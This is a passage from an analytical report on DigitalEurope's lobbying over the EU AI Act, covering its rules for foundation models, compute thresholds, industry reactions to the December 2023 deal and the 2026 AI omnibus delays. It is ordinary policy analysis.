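The signatories' figure of 8% for AI use among European companies was accurate. According to The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025), 7.7% of EU companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2021 and 8.1% in 2023. The share rose to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, still far below the 75% that the signatories gave as the Commission's target for 2030.

The low starting point and the rise are little evidence of the AI Act's effects, because the law did not exist in 2023 and its high-risk rules did not yet apply in 2025. At most, companies could have held back in anticipation. Eurostat's survey data give some support to that idea. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, from the AI Council at the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), reports that 54% of companies that had considered AI gave legal uncertainty as a reason for not using it. More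 of them, 70%, cited a lack of expertise, and the answers do not show which laws worried the companies. Euronews (2026) reported that among all firms with 50 to 249 employees, 10.5% cited a lack of expertise and 5.7% cited cost.

The 3% share of AI unicorns is harder to check. The signatories linked to a list kept by the research company CB Insights, but did not say how many companies they had counted or when. DigitalEurope had used the same percentage in its December 2022 statement, alongside the more direct explanation that private investment in AI was ten times higher in the United States and five times higher in China. Lighter rules for foundation models might have attracted some investors to Europe, but a count of highly valued start-ups cannot show how many.

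### Should the law regulate uses or models?

DigitalEurope's central argument, that the law should regulate uses rather than technology, is stronger than its figures. Developers cannot foresee everything customers will do with a general-purpose model. If the law made them responsible for every possible use, they would have to guess at the risks or forbid useful applications. The 2021 study supports this view, since Renda and colleagues concluded that AI risks are "heavily dependent on the context and the specific use".

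They also found that risks can arise during design and development, and that bad training data can impair a system for as long as it is in use. A developer can examine its data and test the model for known weaknesses without knowing who will use it. Article 28b called for reducing only "reasonably foreseeable" risks. The fact that developers cannot foresee every use is therefore a good reason to limit their responsibility, but not to reduce it to transparency.

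If the developer does not do this work, the companies that build on the model may have to. Just before the final negotiations, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized digital companies, made this case in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*. It argued that large, dominant developers would otherwise shift responsibility for compliance to their customers, and it wanted outside bodies to assess these developers' models. It welcomed deregulation for models from start-ups and medium-sized companies.

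This contradicted DigitalEurope's claim that small firms needed light rules for foundation models. Stricter rules for large developers could mean less work for small companies that adapt their models. The Alliance did not generally favour regulation. Its president, Oliver Grün, agreed that the law should essentially regulate applications, and in *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs* the Alliance later called for a delay.

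Its proposal also suited its members, who would have avoided duties that their largest suppliers had to meet. Market dominance is an imperfect guide to danger, because a little-used model can have dangerous capabilities. It is uncertain how much small firms would have saved. Most of the €319,000 in the 2021 study is for the firm's own procedures, which a better-documented model would not remove. The savings would more likely come from testing and data checks, which that figure leaves out.

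Later interviews suggest the problem was real. Kilian and colleagues found that companies had trouble working out their obligations when their products relied on other companies' models. One healthcare company knew which rules applied to its imaging tools, but became less certain once it added language processing. Under the final law, a company that turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk system must meet the high-risk requirements itself. Kilian and colleagues thought it might be able to pass some of those requirements back to the model's developer.

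### Can anyone measure a "high-impact" model?

The signatories were right that capability is hard to reduce to one number, but a law can use a substitute that is easier to count. The Alliance suggested computing power and the numbers of end users and business users. The Spanish presidency had already proposed computing power and business users. A developer can estimate computing power before training starts, but user numbers become known only after release.

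The Future Society sorted existing models by training computation and counted ten above 10^24 operations, two of them above 10^25 and none above 10^26. The presidency's proposed threshold of 10^26 would have covered no existing model by that test alone, whereas the final law's 10^25 would have covered two, one of them still unconfirmed. So negotiators could measure the difference between models, but where to set the threshold was a political choice.

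The signatories' argument that the concept was not "future proof" was stronger. Better training methods can produce the same capabilities with less computation, so a dangerous model may fall below a fixed threshold. Cheaper chips bring more developers above the threshold, even if their models are no longer exceptional. These are good reasons to revise the threshold regularly and let regulators consider other evidence, but they do not mean that every model needs the same rules.

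## How did DigitalEurope answer the December deal, and what became of its demands?

The negotiators kept binding rules for foundation models. The new duties for most models come close to the transparency DigitalEurope had asked for, but developers of the most capable ones must also meet safety requirements. DigitalEurope's demand for a transition of at least 48 months failed at first, but a 2026 amendment gave that much time to makers of some regulated products.

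### The model rules agreed in December

The last trilogue took 37 hours, according to *The European AI Act is here!* (Breton, 2023), a statement by the EU commissioner responsible for the law. *Political agreement on the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird, lists what the negotiators agreed. Every provider of general-purpose AI would have to supply technical documentation, comply with copyright law and summarise its training data. Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to evaluate and reduce those risks, test the model by attacking it, and report serious incidents to the Commission.

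The law that the EU published on 12 July 2024, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has the same two tiers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces its text with the later changes marked. Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model has to:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities, covering matters such as training, evaluation results and energy consumption;
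- explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it;
- adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs from text and data mining;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk: evaluation, risk reduction, incident reporting and cybersecurity. The law presumes such a risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can contest this for its own model, and the Commission can place a model trained with less computation in the upper tier on other grounds, such as its number of business users. The Commission can also change the threshold. These powers partly address the November signatories' complaint that the tiers were not future proof.

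The open-source exemption is narrower than early reports suggested. Deutsch (2023), in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT*, described free and open-source models as exempt from the basic transparency requirements. The published law exempts their developers from the documentation and information duties but still requires a copyright policy and a training summary. Open-source models with systemic risk must also meet the additional obligations, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

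For ordinary models, this is much less than the Parliament had wanted. Article 28b's duties on risk reduction, data governance, quality management and registration no longer applied to them. The Spanish presidency's November compromise would still have required every provider to evaluate its model, but the final law requires this only in the upper tier. However, the negotiators lowered the threshold the presidency had proposed for that tier, so it covered more models.

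### "We have a deal, but at what cost?"

DigitalEurope responded to the deal on 8 December with *A milestone agreement, but at what cost?* (2023). In it, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl said that DigitalEurope had fully supported an approach based on the uses of AI, but that the "last-minute attempt to regulate foundation models" had reversed this approach. She said companies would spend money on lawyers instead of AI engineers, and she was particularly worried about small software companies with no experience of product legislation.

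The attempt was hardly last-minute, since DigitalEurope had already criticised the Council's and the Parliament's rules in October and only the design of the tiers was new.

Bonefeld-Dahl also exaggerated how far the law had moved away from regulating uses. The bans and the high-risk rules still depended on what a system was for, and the model rules were added to them. But the upper tier does regulate a technology regardless of its use. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal article on the deal, describes the match between systemic risk and highly capable models as one of the deal's difficulties.

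The worry about small software firms was better founded, although it mostly concerned the high-risk rules. A medical device maker already has documented procedures and knows its inspectors. A company that sells recruitment software may have no such procedures or contacts, and would have to learn how product regulation works before it could sell a high-risk system.

DigitalEurope repeated the cost estimate for a firm with 50 employees, more carefully than in November. It wrote "around €300,000" instead of "well over", and attributed the figure to the supporting study instead of the Commission. It still did not mention that the figure applied only to high-risk systems.

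The association wrote that the AI Act, "if done right", could help AI uptake and innovation, and asked the institutions to support smaller companies. It expected the technical work of the following weeks to settle the remaining issues, but did not say which of the new duties it wanted to change.

### Other associations

Bitkom (2023), one of DigitalEurope's German members, was harsher, calling the agreement "a political showcase success at the expense of the economy and society". Its chief executive, Bernhard Rohleder, welcomed codes of practice but complained that they would cover only a small part of the requirements. The published law partly met this complaint by letting providers use a code to show compliance with the duties in both tiers, though the duties themselves remained binding.

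Other industry groups complained mainly about haste. BusinessEurope (2023), a general employers' federation, considered the deal a positive step but found it worrying that the negotiators had "rushed" such a complex law. CCIA Europe predicted in *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023) that strict obligations on model developers would slow innovation and could drive companies out of Europe. It welcomed one change, which allowed developers to show that a system in a listed field did not pose a high risk.

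The European DIGITAL SME Alliance took the opposite view of the model rules. It said the threshold probably covered only three companies, all American, and that small firms building on their models would gain legal certainty. The Alliance had lobbied for this kind of division, but its president, Oliver Grün, still warned that the EU was introducing many rules overall and might prevent innovation.

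Consumer and civil rights groups thought the law was too weak. Meyer (2023) reported in *A lot of people aren't happy with Europe's new AI Act* that the consumer organisation BEUC expected the law to leave virtual assistants "basically unregulated". The digital rights network EDRi objected to exemptions for police and migration authorities. But Jeannette Gorzala of the European AI Forum, which represents AI entrepreneurs, expected the provisions for smaller companies to strengthen European start-ups. DigitalEurope therefore did not speak for all of the European industry it wanted to protect.

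### The demands compared with the law

The table combines requests from DigitalEurope's October paper with those in the November statement.

| | Asked in 2023 | Enacted in 2024 | In force after the 2026 omnibus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary models | Transparency only | Documentation, information for customers, copyright duties | Unchanged |
| Tiers by capability | None | Safety duties for models with systemic risk | Unchanged |
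| Open-source models | Exemption from most duties | Exemption from documentation and information duties, unless the model has systemic risk | Unchanged |
| Copyright | No new duty | Compliance policy and training summary | Unchanged |
| Systems in a listed field that pose no significant risk | Provider keeps its assessment on file | Provider keeps it on file and registers the system | Registration requires less information |
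| Product-safety laws | No conflicts or duplication | AI Act applies alongside them | Machinery gets its own AI rules; the Commission can limit duplicate duties elsewhere |
| Inspection bodies | Automatic recognition | Existing bodies may assess AI under certain conditions | They may continue, but must apply for designation by 28 January 2028 |
| Transition | At least 48 months | 6 to 36 months, depending on the rule | 40 months for high-risk uses, 48 for high-risk AI in regulated products |

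DigitalEurope did best on the classification of high-risk systems. Providers can decide for themselves that a system in a listed field poses no significant risk, without waiting for an authority to object. DigitalEurope gained almost nothing on copyright, although the law requires a summary of the training content rather than a list of every protected work.

The division of duties also departed from DigitalEurope's request that companies be free to allocate responsibilities by contract. Since 2026, if another company turns a provider's system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing, unless it has clearly ruled out such a change. Suppliers of AI models used in high-risk systems must agree in writing what help they will give. Both can now be fined if they don't comply. This helps small firms with little bargaining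 power.

### The 2026 omnibus

The law entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most high-risk rules were due to apply two years later, and those for regulated products a year after that. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI omnibus, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The second is 48 months and a day after the law entered into force. DigitalEurope had wanted at least that long for the whole law, including the bans, which have applied since February 2025.

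Some manufacturers have longer to comply in practice. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

The omnibus also let all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality management system, an option previously limited to firms with fewer than ten employees. Setting up and running a quality management system made up much of the cost estimate that DigitalEurope had quoted since 2023.

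#### Machinery and medical devices

In their joint letter of 12 March 2026, DigitalEurope and its co-signatories asked for a more fundamental change to the rules for regulated products. They wanted to move the sectors already covered by product-safety frameworks from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of EU product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but reach manufacturers of Section B products through those products' own legislation. The signatories also wanted the Commission to propose the delay as a separate law so that the institutions could adopt it quickly.

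The letter lists 48 associations, including DigitalEurope itself and the European associations of car makers, drug companies and the rail industry.

The negotiators had expected to finish in late April, but disagreement over Annex I held them up, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a deal on the night of 6 to 7 May. It moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices, radio equipment, toys and lifts in Section A. The postponement of the high-risk rules stayed in the same law, which the European Parliament approved in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of those rules would otherwise have applied.

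In DigitalEurope's *AI omnibus* (2026), Bonefeld-Dahl summed up the result as "Draghi 1, Red Tape 0", referring to Mario Draghi's report on European competitiveness. DigitalEurope called the machinery change a "major win", but complained that medical technology companies still faced overlapping obligations even though the Commission had proposed a solution in December.

DigitalEurope overstated what the change would save. It wrote that manufacturers would no longer face a "double conformity assessment", which would spare a typical small firm up to €600,000 in the first year. But the AI Act had already made its requirements part of the existing product assessment, so it did not require a second one. Machinery makers will also still face equivalent AI requirements, including those on quality management, which the Commission has to write into the machinery law by August 2028. The €600,000 was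 also an estimate of compliance costs in general, not of the part caused by duplication.

Manufacturers in other sectors gained smaller concessions. AI that serves only convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety, so fewer products will be high-risk. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where an existing product law already gives equivalent protection and the AI Act's requirements can be limited. The benefit to medical device companies will depend on what the Commission writes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who believes that the AI Act overregulates, called the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and thought that Brussels had mainly bought itself time.

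#### The model rules today

The omnibus did not change the duties on general-purpose models. They have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, according to *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, which the Parliament's research service (EPRS) updated in October 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

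There are still no harmonised standards for these models, and by October the Commission had not requested any. The Commission instead points developers to a code of practice. The code resembles those France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023, except that the underlying duties are binding.

The omnibus also strengthened the Commission's AI Office. It now supervises most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and has new powers to investigate and fine their providers. A developer such as Google therefore faces more central supervision than under the 2024 text.

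### Did the lobbying change the outcome?

Industry had better access than its critics. Senior Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI in 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics or research institutes. Members of the Parliament registered 277 meetings on AI, 185 of them with industry.

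We can learn little about DigitalEurope from these figures. Corporate Europe Observatory focused on Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, and did not mention the association. Its data on the Parliament's meetings end on 12 October, six weeks before the joint statement. Google, Microsoft and Meta were DigitalEurope members, so they could lobby through it as well as on their own, which makes it harder to tell which channel mattered.

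Microsoft favoured rules for only the most capable models, while Google asked the negotiators to reject the special tier for advanced ones. DigitalEurope's November statement was closer to Google's position, but the tier survived. Microsoft also wanted to remove references to independent experts, and the final law does not require developers to have outsiders evaluate their models. This outcome matches the request more clearly, but the cause is uncertain because the US government had also suggested weakening the requirement for independence.

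Breton said that companies "backed by non-EU countries" had tried to discourage the EU from legislating. He was celebrating the deal and had good reason to present it as a victory over lobbyists, but its binding upper tier shows that the lobbyists didn't get everything they wanted.

The press had reported the three governments' paper a few days before DigitalEurope's letter appeared, so the letter could have encouraged the governments to hold their position, but it did not give them the idea. National associations may have lobbied the governments earlier in private.

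The outcome is mixed evidence of the letter's influence. Negotiators kept the tiers and lowered the threshold, against the signatories' wishes, but they dropped the duty to evaluate ordinary models, which brought that tier closer to the transparency the letter supported. France, Germany and Italy also wanted lighter rules, and their votes in the Council gave them far more leverage than a trade association had.

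Late standards are a simpler explanation for the 2026 delay than lobbying. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed both the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one in August. According to EPRS, the first of these standards appeared only in October 2026. The omnibus gives late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay. The proposal also predated DigitalEurope's March letter, since the EU's data protection authorities had given their opinion on it in January.

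DigitalEurope was right to warn in 2023 that companies would need the standards well before the rules applied. But companies' own experts help write those standards, and an anonymous participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that large firms have whole teams for this work. Industry was therefore involved in the work it was waiting for, though that does not mean anyone delayed it on purpose.

The machinery change is the most likely example of DigitalEurope's influence. The signatories asked for it in March and got it in May, and Bonefeld-Dahl said this was what happened "when legislators listen to industry". But the signatories, who included MedTech Europe and COCIR, made the same request for medical devices and radio equipment in the same letter, and the negotiators refused. The machinery request must therefore have had some advantage besides the letter, such as support from particular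 governments or the machinery industry's own lobbying.
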